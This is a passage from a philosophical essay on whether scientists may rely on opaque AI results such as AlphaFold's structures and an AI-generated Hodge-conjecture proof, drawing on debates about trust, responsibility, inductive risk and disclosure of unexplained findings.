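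The no-miracles argument also doesn't show what a successful model is accurate about. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits predicted the planets' positions accurately but got the forces on them badly wrong. Rowbottom and colleagues limit their conclusion to the subject of the model's task, and they accept that it doesn't show how the model represents that subject. For AlphaFold, the argument gives good support to the claim that the network represents the shapes of natural proteins, but much less to the claim that it represents the process that produces them.

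The calculation also requires a count of failures. Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that nobody has access to the countless failed attempts to train a reliable network. Suppose people know of 1,000 models, of which 300 succeed, but developers discarded another 1,500 failures without reporting them. The equation becomes 0.9x + 0.1(2,500 − x) = 300, so x is about 62, and only about 19% of the successful models are accurate. With 2,000 discarded failures, all 300 successes could be flukes. Unreported failures matter a great deal when a model has passed one easy test that its own developers set, but they matter less for AlphaFold, because a useless model would have far less than a 10% chance of doing so well in a blind competition.

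### Accepting a prediction without believing it

Anyone who rejects the no-miracles argument still has to say what scientists commit themselves to when they rely on a successful theory. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen proposed that accepting a theory means believing it is *empirically adequate* (everything it implies about observable things is true) and committing oneself to using it in research. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons in this sense and remain agnostic about whether electrons exist.

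Van Fraassen counts as observable only what people can detect with their unaided senses. Nobody can see a protein's atoms that way, so on his view a biologist can be as agnostic about a structure that a laboratory worked out from X-ray measurements as about one that AlphaFold predicted. Most biologists would want to draw the line elsewhere, but they can still borrow his general idea. They would believe that AlphaFold's predictions usually match experimental structures for the kinds of protein people have tested it on, and work with a particular prediction without believing that it is correct.

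Paul Horwich objected in 1991 that accepting a theory in this way is not really different from believing it, because someone who uses a theory to predict, explain and plan experiments already does everything a believer does. But scientists sometimes work with claims that contradict each other. A physicist may treat water as a continuous fluid to calculate how it flows through a pipe, and as a collection of molecules to explain how a drop of ink spreads. She can't consistently believe that both descriptions are literally true, but she can accept each for its own purpose.

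Whether scientists believe a result or merely accept it also affects what they do when something goes wrong. A drug chemist who believes a predicted structure will first look for other reasons why her molecules don't bind. If she has merely accepted it, she should suspect the structure early, and perhaps pay for an experiment to check it before designing another hundred molecules.

A drawback of acceptance is that it leaves the model's success unexplained. Rowbottom and colleagues note that if a successful model contains accurate hypotheses that nobody has seen, scientists have a reason to look for them. A scientist who only accepts the model's outputs has less reason to search for such hypotheses.

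### Zakharova's trilemma

Daria Zakharova, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that mere acceptance is too weak for AlphaFold. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* she sets out three claims that each seem plausible but can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- A prediction that nobody has confirmed by experiment is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
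- Scientific knowledge can't be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human knows it and no human has any way of getting at it.

Scientists build on structures from AlphaFold's database as they do on other scientific knowledge. Requiring a known theory for knowledge explains why astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, while a guru with a good record of guessing which discoveries will win Nobel Prizes doesn't know which will win next. If a black box of information fell from the sky and nobody could open it, its contents wouldn't become part of science.

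The claims clash because most of AlphaFold's predictions are unconfirmed, and no human knows a general principle of protein folding from which to derive them. If such a principle supports the predictions, it is in the network, where no human can access it. But if scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, that principle isn't scientific knowledge, and neither are the predictions that depend on it.

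Zakharova accepts that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque. She starts from Alexander Bird's theory that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise and doesn't have to be in anyone's mind. Bird counts something as scientific knowledge if it is propositional, if mechanisms filter out falsehoods, and if people or institutions can use it as an input for action or further research. A result published in a journal can meet these conditions even if everyone has forgotten it. Zakharova thinks that both AlphaFold's predictions and the principle inside the network meet them.

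Anyone can read a forgotten article in a library, and Bird says that this kind of access is the principal means by which knowledge plays its role in society. Zakharova has to treat such access as a mere accident of how humans have done science so far, which is a serious drawback of her view. She must then say that science knows how proteins fold, although no scientist does and perhaps none ever will. This would be little help to a biologist who wants to know why a misfolded protein causes disease.

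Zakharova's solution also requires AlphaFold to contain a principle of folding. She grants this for the sake of argument and leaves open whether the network relies on shortcuts unrelated to how proteins fold. But AlphaFold 3's predictions respond only weakly to drastic changes in an enzyme's binding site, which is some evidence of shortcuts. Even if the network contains a principle, that principle doesn't clearly meet Bird's conditions. Reviewers and competitions have tested AlphaFold's outputs, not any principle behind them, and researchers use only the outputs. Zakharova replies that the network's inner mechanism effectively drives researchers' decisions. By the same reasoning, the unknown mechanism of metformin drives doctors' decisions to prescribe it, but it doesn't follow that science knows how metformin works.

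We seem to lose less by giving up the requirement that an unconfirmed prediction must follow from known theory. A prediction derived from a good theory can still be wrong. In 1859 Le Verrier used Newton's law again to predict a planet inside the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Zakharova considers a looser requirement, under which a prediction could also qualify if it came from enough data and errors were filtered out in other reliable ways. She rejects it because people would learn from it only that AlphaFold is reliable, which they already know. But that is an advantage for someone who doubts that there is a hidden principle.

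One could also deny that AlphaFold's untested predictions are knowledge. Zakharova thinks that calling them "quasi-knowledge" makes no difference, because scientists treat predicted and experimental structures the same way in practice. But scientists don't treat them quite the same. CASP's assessors score predictions against experiments, and when the two disagree, they attribute the error to the program unless they find something wrong with the experiment. Acceptance fits this practice better than knowledge does, because it lets biologists use a prediction without treating it as equal to the measurements that could overturn it.

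### Outputs as conjectures

Where a claim came from matters much less if a later test will settle whether it is true. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the *context of justification*, in which they show that the ideas are right. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody will ask her to explain the dream if her experiments support the idea. Duede argues that scientists can use an opaque network in the same way, treating its outputs as hints about where to look and then justifying what they find by other means.

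His example is from knot theory. Mathematicians describe a knot by its *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however someone bends or stretches it. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and a group of mathematicians working with DeepMind suspected a connection between the two kinds. They trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the *signature* from a list of geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so there was probably a connection.

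The researchers then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric quantity. Three mattered most, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, which they conjectured was closely related to the signature. Alex Davies and colleagues report in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021) that their first conjecture agreed with several large datasets but was false. They found counterexamples, changed the statement and proved the new version. Mathematicians can follow every step of the proof without relying on the network.

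The false start supports Duede's proposal. If the mathematicians had treated the network's success as enough evidence, they would have believed something false. Because they still had to prove the conjecture, they lost only some time to the error.

The proposal doesn't help when people use an output without testing it. Duede acknowledges this and gives the example of protein folding, where researchers treat AlphaFold's structures as findings. Nobody could confirm 200 million structures by experiment, and having to would defeat the purpose of predicting them. A doctor who acts on a network's diagnosis is in a similar position, because the patient needs treatment before anyone can find out whether the diagnosis was right.

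Many projects fall between these cases. When chemists design a molecule to fit a predicted structure and test only the molecule, the molecule is a conjecture in Duede's sense, but the structure isn't. If the molecule works and the chemists publish the structure alongside it, biologists may cite the structure as established, even though nobody has tested it. Researchers could prevent this by labelling a predicted structure as untested wherever they reuse it.

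Peters (2024) argues in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that the boundary between discovery and justification is less strict than this suggests. Historical scientists, such as those who study fossils, often use speculation to connect scattered evidence. A guess about how an extinct animal lived may show why an odd wear pattern on its teeth is relevant, and the teeth then support the wider story. An opaque model's output could play the same role as the guess. In such a case, though, the teeth provide the evidence, and the guess only helps people see what the teeth are evidence for.

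### Trusting someone who has the reasons

Scientists often use claims they haven't tested themselves, most of them from other scientists. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that this is often the only rational choice. One of his examples was a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. Each had good reasons to believe that the others had good reasons for their parts. Hardwig thought that one could say either that each author knows the result without having most of the evidence for it, or that only the group knows it.

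Such dependence has a limit. "The chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere," Hardwig wrote, and he thought it had to end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but he knows that the mathematician has a good reputation and that referees have checked her work. Duede, who uses this example, calls these *higher-order* reasons, because they are reasons to think someone has good *first-order* reasons, in this case the proof. Higher-order reasons are worth something only if the first-order reasons exist.

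On the day the Lean community certified the Riemann proof, the first-order reasons were in a file that anyone could download, but nobody had them in mind. The chain of trust led instead to people who understood why Lean's kernel would have rejected a false step. AlphaFold doesn't produce such a file. Its computations are available, but as far as anyone knows they don't amount to an argument that a protein has the predicted shape.

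### Koskinen's gap

In later work, Hardwig argued that depending on colleagues in this way requires trust in their character as well as their skill. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) builds on this idea, using Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. A colleague who invents data betrays others in a way that a collapsing shelf does not. Scientists therefore need to trust one another in a moral sense, and peer review doesn't remove this need, since someone has to trust the reviewers.

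Scientists must also trust each other's value judgements. Someone who develops a test for melanoma has to decide how many unnecessary biopsies to accept for each additional cancer the test catches. Colleagues who use the test depend on that decision, often without knowing that anyone made it.

Instruments don't usually cause a problem for this view. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the engineers who built it, just as people crossing a bridge trust its builders rather than the bridge. According to Koskinen, relying on an opaque instrument is acceptable as long as somebody understands how it works, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust.

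Many AI systems don't meet this condition, because they are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Even their developers can't fully understand how they work, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them. The systems can't take responsibility themselves, because they aren't agents. Scientists therefore have nobody to trust, even though they depend on these systems in a way they previously depended only on people.

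Koskinen illustrates the danger with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues (2018). They designed a small, colourful sticker that made image classifiers identify almost any scene containing it as a toaster, whatever the lighting. A scientist may miss a less obvious mistake, and if she doesn't understand the classifier, she can't tell in advance where to look for one.

Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and her AI system could form a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for both. Some philosophers who accept extended agents require the human to be able to notice when something goes wrong inside the machine, but people can't do this with an opaque system. Andy Clark doesn't require this, since people don't monitor their own memory either. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life. Historians, for example, don't accept people's recollections without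 question, because they know how memory fails.

She agrees that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists justify using opaque systems, but says it covers only reliance and leaves out responsibility. She concludes that the leading account of why scientists may depend on one another doesn't cover what they now do, but not that they should stop using these systems. She also accepts Duede's point that opacity is harmless when scientists use a system only to find hypotheses, which they then justify separately.

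### Answering for a system without understanding it

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. He argues that relying on an opaque system requires empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context where people use it, not trust in someone who understands it. Trust still matters, because trustworthy researchers must have carried out the tests properly.

This changes whom scientists need to trust. A biologist who uses AlphaFold needs CASP's organisers to have kept the answers secret and its assessors to have scored the predictions honestly. She doesn't need anyone at DeepMind to know why AlphaFold works. The organisers and assessors can betray her trust, and they fully understand the parts of the tests they are answerable for. Ortmann therefore keeps Koskinen's moral trust between people but drops her requirement that somebody understand the instrument.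 His answer depends on how good the tests are, so it doesn't cover proteins unlike any that AlphaFold has been tested on.

Testers can also reveal some value judgements. If they report how many melanomas a network misses and how many needless biopsies it recommends, doctors can judge that trade-off without knowing how the network arrives at it. But testers may overlook a group of patients for whom the trade-off is worse.

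Peters proposes that people can take full responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen assumes that they must understand everything relevant about how it produces its outputs. Peters points out that parents are responsible for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they often don't understand why the child did it and a child's brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they couldn't take responsibility even for their own conclusions.

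Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would excuse AI companies. They choose how to build and release their systems, and they shouldn't be able to avoid blame by saying nobody understands the result. He adds that scientists can often avoid the problem by using simpler models that people can understand and that sometimes predict just as well.

The example of the child is too weak to support Peters's argument. Parents who pay for a broken window are liable for what their child did, but they aren't vouching for what the child says, and a scientist who uses a prediction wants someone to vouch for it. A company could likewise promise to compensate anyone harmed by its model's errors without giving scientists a reason to believe the next prediction. Peters's definition is stronger than his example because it requires the developers to keep the system reliable.

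Peters's comparison with researchers also faces an objection that Koskinen had already raised. It usually doesn't matter how a scientist arrived at a claim, because she has to justify it in public with evidence that others can examine. Peters replies that people often make up such justifications afterwards, and that software can produce similar explanations for a network's outputs. But a proof is valid even if its author found the theorem in some other way and can't remember how. An explanation of a network's output is usually a claim about the network, such as which parts of an image affected its answer, and that claim can be correct even when the answer is wrong.

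### Neither instruments nor experts

Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, but that philosophers don't yet have a good account of why. He rejects the idea that a good track record is enough to justify this reliance. Developers can train several networks that do equally well on the same test and then behave differently in use. The track record doesn't show which will fail, and unusual cases come up often enough in many fields for this to matter.

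He then compares networks with two kinds of instrument. One kind, such as the Geiger counter, depends on a physical process. Radiation passing through the gas in the counter's tube frees an electron, which frees more electrons, and the resulting avalanche produces a measurable charge. People can rely on such a process without understanding it, once they have established the conditions under which the instrument works. Galileo used telescopes although nobody at the time could fully explain how their lenses worked.

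A computer simulation has no such physical link to what it represents. Scientists rely on it because they know its equations, the methods for solving them and when those methods work. Duede argues that a deep network offers neither a physical link nor this kind of knowledge. No physical process connects a protein to AlphaFold's output the way one connects radiation to the counter's reading, and nobody knows the principles by which the network gets from a sequence to a structure.

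Networks also differ from experts, who can give reasons that their colleagues can evaluate. Even if a network has something like reasons, nobody can examine them directly. Current techniques estimate how its output would change if the input were slightly different, and researchers have to guess the reasons from those estimates.

Metformin fits Duede's account of physical instruments well. Doctors don't know how it works, but each dose sets off a causal process in the body, and human bodies are similar enough for trials on some patients to be good evidence about others. No comparable physical law keeps a network reliable between the cases people have tested, as the toaster sticker shows. Still, a reliabilist could reply that Duede has only shown that networks need more testing than thermometers. Duede expects progress to come from experimenting on the networks, which is also how people learned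 to trust many instruments before they understood them.

### The premises that matter

Koskinen, Ortmann and Peters agree that an accountable person must vouch for an opaque system, but they disagree about what that person must know. Koskinen thinks the person must know how the system works, while Ortmann and Peters think it is enough to know how well it works and in which cases. Duede's doubts about track records matter here because, if a good record is little evidence of how a system will handle new cases, nobody can know how well it will work without knowing more about what is inside it.

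Whether the weaker requirement is enough seems to depend on how soon errors come to light. Doctors usually learn within days whether a patient has sepsis, so staff at the University of Michigan's hospital didn't need to understand their sepsis model to notice its false alerts and switch it off. Somebody there could keep the system under control, as Peters asks.

An error in a predicted protein structure may never be discovered, because the laboratory using the structure doesn't plan to determine it by experiment. If a project based on the structure fails, the chemists will have many other possible explanations. The developers can't correct errors that nobody reports, and the assessors can vouch only for predictions about the proteins they tested. Neither group can vouch for a prediction about an unusual protein, so whoever relies on it without an experiment is responsible for that decision.

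## Using a result before it is understood

Doctors relied on treatments they couldn't explain long before biologists had AlphaFold. In October 1846 a surgeon in Boston used ether to anaesthetise a man while operating on a tumour in his neck. Surgeons in London were using ether before the end of the year. Researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics make people unconscious.

### Ether, lithium and metformin

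*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) cites general anaesthesia and lithium as precedents for using a treatment that works in clinical trials before anyone fully understands it. But controlled trials hardly existed in 1846, and surgeons adopted ether because its effect was immediate and too large to need statistics. Its dangers, and those of the newer anaesthetic chloroform, were harder to judge. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a healthy fifteen-year-old, died minutes after inhaling chloroform to have a toenail removed. Doctors went on using chloroform for about a century, and for decades they argued over whether it killed by stopping the breathing or the heart. This mattered in practice because an anaesthetist needed to know whether to watch the patient's chest or feel the pulse.

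The evidence for lithium was better. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania. He had tried it because of a theory about toxins in urine that turned out to be wrong. Danish researchers compared it with a placebo in 1954, and many trials followed. Nobody is sure even now why it steadies mood. An effective dose is not far below a toxic one, so doctors regularly measure the lithium in their patients' blood to keep it below the toxic level.

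Metformin has an even longer history, which Carter traces through herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. Carter warns that discoveries made by AI may lack such a history. But even a long record with one drug is a poor guide to similar drugs. Phenformin, which is chemically similar to metformin, also lowered blood sugar, but in some patients it caused a fatal build-up of lactic acid. American regulators took phenformin off the market in the late 1970s and did not approve metformin until 1994, decades after French doctors had begun to prescribe it. If regulators had fully understood how both drugs worked, they might have determined much sooner how far metformin shared the danger.

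### London's case for accuracy

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses this kind of history to argue against demanding explanations from medical AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He thinks accuracy can matter more than explanation, especially where medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, because a plausible explanation may be false. Doctors who insist on an explanation could reject an accurate system in favor of a less accurate one they can follow. London would rather regulators require careful testing and limit each system to the tasks on which it has done well.

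A trial of two heart drugs supports his distrust of explanations. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. This reasoning seemed sound until Debra Echt and colleagues reported the trial's results in 1991. Of 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

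Trials like this one measure what happens when people act on a result, which a test of accuracy may miss. In the 1990s researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Rich Caruana and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the hospital usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. If doctors had relied on the prediction to decide whom to send home, they would have taken away the treatment that made it accurate.

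A randomised trial avoids this mistake because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups differ in little else. Its organisers also record the dose, the kinds of patient who took part and the harms they suffered, and they can stop early if too many patients get worse. Testing an AI system on old records has none of these features, but researchers could run a trial of the system, with some doctors using its advice and others working as usual.

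The medical precedents apply directly to a drug that an AI system proposes, because doctors can test it as they would any other drug. They apply less well to a diagnostic model that its developers keep updating. Metformin, by contrast, is the same molecule it was seventy years ago, so every new patient adds to the evidence about it.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can decide whether there is enough evidence for a claim without considering how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs much stronger evidence to say that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than to say that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

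Suppose that acting on a correct result brings a benefit B, acting on a wrong one does harm L, and doing nothing counts as zero. If the result is correct with probability p, the average gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(L + B). This threshold is 50% when the harm equals the benefit, and about 98% (50/51) when the harm is fifty times the benefit.

To support a failure rate below 2%, testers need about 150 independent tests without a failure, by the 3/n rule. If the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, they need about 30,000, which may be more cases than exist.

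They can also lower the threshold by making mistakes less harmful. Suppose doctors monitor patients closely enough to catch most errors early, and the harm falls from fifty times the benefit to five times. The threshold then drops from 98% to 83%. Doctors use blood tests in a similar way for patients on lithium. Small, reversible steps help for the same reason, so a new model might be tried in one hospital before the others adopt it.

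The benefit also depends on the alternatives. A patient with no other treatment left has much more to gain from an unexplained drug than a patient with a mild headache, so a doctor can reasonably give it to the first and refuse it to the second on the same evidence.

Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let each user apply their own threshold. This is good advice for anyone who publishes a predictive model, since they can't foresee every use. But Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability must first decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

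Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such decisions come up long before anyone states a conclusion. In one of her examples, from research on the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver at different times and counted different numbers of cancers. Whoever classifies a borderline slide has to decide whether a false alarm or a missed cancer would be worse. The people who labelled a trained network's examples and the developers who set the penalties for each type of error have already made many of these decisions. A user who gets only a probability from the network can't undo them.

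Heidari and Mohseni conclude that when a choice of method depends on how harmful an error would be, scientists should make it together with the people whom the research affects. That seems right for a cancer test, but it would be cumbersome for every threshold in every laboratory.

The formula requires an estimate of p, which is a particular weakness when the result is opaque. Test results are a reasonable basis for the estimate when the new case resembles the tested ones. For an engineered protein unlike any in the tests, nobody has a good estimate, and putting a confident number into the formula would only hide that. Someone who understood the mechanism could at least say whether the protein's differences from the tested ones were likely to matter.

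### Intellectual debt

The calculation so far covers one result at a time, but Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, is more worried about what happens when unexplained results accumulate. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), he compares them with the technical debt that programmers take on when they use a quick fix and postpone the proper repair. People who use an unexplained answer benefit at once, but someone may later have to find the explanation under worse conditions. One of Zittrain's examples is modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, although according to its leaflet nobody fully knows how.

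Using a single result that no one understands may do no harm for decades. Problems start when several such results interact. If doctors don't know how twenty drugs work, they can't reliably predict which combinations are dangerous. Testing every pair would take 190 studies for twenty drugs and 4,950 for a hundred, not counting combinations of three or more.

Zittrain also describes an accident on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen found that two booksellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each rule was simple and would have made sense if the competitor's price stayed fixed, but nobody was looking at both. Together they raised both prices by about 27% a round,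 enough to turn $100 into more than $1.7 million in 42 rounds.

Scientific results can depend on earlier results. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 earlier results to be correct, each is 99% certain, and their errors are independent. The probability that all 20 are correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 100 results it is about 37%. If any of the results is wrong, the argument for the conclusion fails, though the conclusion might still be true for some other reason. A decision that requires 98% certainty could rest on only about two such results. To rest on 20, each would have to be about 99.9% certain.

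Scientists have always built on work they haven't checked, so this risk isn't unique to AI. Their usual protection is that someone who understands a result may notice when a new finding conflicts with it. A biochemist who knows why an enzyme needs zinc will be suspicious of a paper that reports it working without zinc. If nobody knows why either result holds, the conflict can go unnoticed until something built on both of them fails.

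Errors with a common source need a different calculation. Suppose all 20 results come from one AI system, and there is a 1% chance that a single flaw has spoiled every one of them. A conclusion that needs all 20 is then 99% safe, compared with 82% if the errors were independent, because the argument can fail in only one way. But a field that has drawn 20 separate conclusions, one from each result, now has a 1% chance of losing all of them together, which would practically never happen with independent errors. The expected number of failures is 0.2 in both cases, but a field can usually repair one faulty result using the others, and it can't do that if they are all faulty.

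Something like this happened on a small scale after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. The company withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to make clearer which results depended on which. It caught the error before outsiders had much time to build on the papers. Finding every argument that relied on them would have been much harder a year later.

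### Four rules for unexplained findings

Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules to keep this debt visible. The rules govern what scientists may present as understood. They don't forbid using a verified result that nobody understands, although Heidari and Mohseni think preserving human understanding is one of the purposes of science.

Under the first rule, a paper that reports a result found by AI must state whether any human can explain why it holds. Heidari and Mohseni prefer this to rules about how researchers should work, because nobody can see whether a scientist thought about a problem before asking an AI system. Colleagues can catch a false claim to understand a result by asking the author to explain it. But a yes or no may be too crude. Pharmacologists, for example, can explain part of what metformin does, including that it reduces the amount of sugar the liver releases. The statement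 would be more useful if it specified what was lacking, such as a known mechanism or an argument short enough to survey.

The second rule requires anyone whose argument relies on such a finding to say so. Otherwise, unexplained results could spread through the literature as if somebody understood them. Authors who build on that argument would also have to repeat the disclosure. If one paper uses an opaque result, a second builds on the first, and a third builds on the second, the third paper's authors may never have heard of the original result, although their conclusion depends on it. Heidari and Mohseni suggest machine-readable disclosures, so that a program could trace the whole chain. They admit that the program could check whether a disclosure was complete but not whether it was accurate.

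Heidari and Mohseni's third rule is that funders should pay for work that explains verified findings, and universities should give researchers credit for it. This rule probably requires the most money and the largest change of habit. A scientist who spends two years explaining a result that everybody already accepts may have little to show a hiring committee. Heidari and Mohseni also concede that time spent explaining a result that works could otherwise be spent looking for a new one.

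Because nobody can explain everything, the fourth rule is that researchers should start with findings whose failure would do great harm or be hard to reverse, those on which many others depend, and those that affect which questions people think worth pursuing. The first priority follows from the argument about inductive risk and the second from Zittrain's. The order can't stay fixed, because a lemma that nobody uses today may support fifty papers in five years. Someone has to keep counting how many results depend on each finding, and good records of dependence would make that possible.

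Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that companies that release results aren't bound by the norms of a scientific community. A journal can't require a label from a company that posts its manuscripts on its own site, but it can require one from every author who later uses those manuscripts.

### The urgent-need track

Heidari and Mohseni's *urgent-need track* exempts research from these rules when a faster answer could save so many lives that the research should skip the work of understanding. Scientists might then hand both the experiments and the interpretation of the data to AI. A doctor who prescribes a well-tested but unexplained drug doesn't need this exemption.

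They would allow this on four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional. The people whom the research affects, or their legitimate representatives, must decide on it democratically. The researchers must disclose that they have set understanding aside. Their results must also get priority in later work to explain such findings. Even then, accountable people must still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

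An emergency leaves little time for a democratic decision, but a parliament could agree in advance which kinds of emergency qualify and who may declare one, as many countries do for epidemics. Keeping the exception from becoming routine is harder. Nearly every cancer laboratory could argue that faster research would save many lives, and Heidari and Mohseni don't say how large the stakes must be to count as exceptional.

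Their conditions also include no end date. The case of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, shows why one would help. In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its emergency use for patients in hospital with COVID-19. It revoked the authorisation in June, after a large British trial had found no benefit. The agency could reverse its decision fairly easily because it had never treated the authorisation as a normal approval. An urgent-need track could similarly lapse after a few months unless its supporters justified it again.

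Heidari and Mohseni's best argument for the track is that in a crisis people will use results they don't understand, regardless of the rules. If they have to do it openly, others can at least object.

### A case of the Hodge conjecture

One of OpenAI's October manuscripts is a good test of the four rules because a mathematician is already benefiting from it. It contains a claimed proof, by OpenAI's model, of one case of the Hodge conjecture, which is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. Mathematicians can use methods from calculus to pick out certain features, called Hodge classes, of shapes defined by polynomial equations. The conjecture is that all of these features come from smaller shapes inside the original that are also defined by polynomial equations. The claimed proof covers CM abelian varieties, which are relatives of the doughnut's surface, often in many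 dimensions, that have unusually many symmetries.

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist and postdoctoral researcher in London, found in October that the proof bore directly on his work. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) reports that he told the Financial Times it was good to have the problem solved, but that he didn't know whether anyone yet understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the same interview, adds that the result spared him some technical complications and that the proof still had to be verified.

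That last detail matters because Heidari and Mohseni wrote their rules for verified findings. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, lists the Hodge proof as "not formalized", so no proof assistant has checked it either. An honest label would state both that the proof has not yet passed the checks mathematicians accept and that nobody is known to be able to explain it. A reader who saw only the second statement might assume that the proof was as secure as the one Lean's checkers accepted for the Riemann hypothesis.

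Mathematicians should find it easy to declare that a result depends on an earlier one, because they have done so for generations. Number theorists have published many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Kim could prove that if the Hodge conjecture holds for CM abelian varieties, then his own result follows. People could check and understand that statement completely, and it would still be true even if OpenAI's proof turned out to be wrong. A chemist who has based a drug on a mistaken protein structure can usually keep much less of the work.

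The declarations would matter because other results already depend on this one. *What the Machine Invented* notes that several papers in the same group use it. Together with earlier theorems by James Milne, the result would also settle the Tate conjecture, an arithmetic counterpart of Hodge's, for abelian varieties over finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements).

Ordinary mathematical prose can hide the status of such a result. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (November 2026) states in its introduction that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties "was proved" and gives a reference. Mathematicians normally write this way, but readers can't tell from the sentence whether anyone has checked or understood the proof. The paper's main argument seems to rest on a different theorem, by Eyal Markman, so the rule on dependence would probably not apply to it. But another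 author could easily copy the sentence without following up the reference and then use the result as a premise.

Infobae reports that OpenAI has promised, without giving dates, to fund workshops and conferences explaining its results. The money would be welcome, but a company has reasons to favour its most impressive results over those that most need scrutiny. Public funders who followed the fourth rule might choose differently.

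By that rule, the Hodge proof ranks low for practical harm but high for the number of results that depend on it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, so a mistake would mostly waste mathematicians' time. Suppose the proof would save a researcher six months if correct and waste a year if wrong. Because the harm is twice the benefit, it is reasonable to build on the proof if it is more than 67% likely to be correct. The researcher could accept lower odds if an error would still leave them with a conditional theorem.

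Mathematicians would first check the proof, either by having specialists referee it or by formalising it in Lean. If it held up, they could then look for the reason it works. Aaronson expects that people who understood the new ideas in these papers could use them for many other things, some of them practical. Heidari and Mohseni leave this benefit out of their priorities because they rank findings mainly by what could go wrong. A funder could reasonably also pay for explanations of results that look likely to lead to other useful work, even when a mistake in them would hurt nobody.

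## Working out why a result holds

A funder who pays people to explain a verified result needs a way to tell whether they have succeeded. People may read a long published explanation and still not understand the result, and researchers can feel that they understand it when they don't.

### Tests of understanding

In 2005 the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a standard for understanding that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, quote their definition, which says that people can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise "without performing exact calculations". De Regt's example is a gas in a sealed container. Someone who pictures the gas as fast-moving molecules can see without an equation that heating it will raise the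 pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

For a result from a machine, this suggests three tasks. The person should predict new outputs without using the machine, answer "what if" questions about changes that would make the result fail, and extend the result to a case the explanation didn't cover. Someone who has memorised examples may manage the first task and fail the other two. Someone who has learned a persuasive but false story may answer every "what if" question fluently, so the tester needs questions whose answers are known from another source. Specialists may know enough to do well without any explanation, so the tester should put the same questions to similar specialists who haven't seen the explanation.

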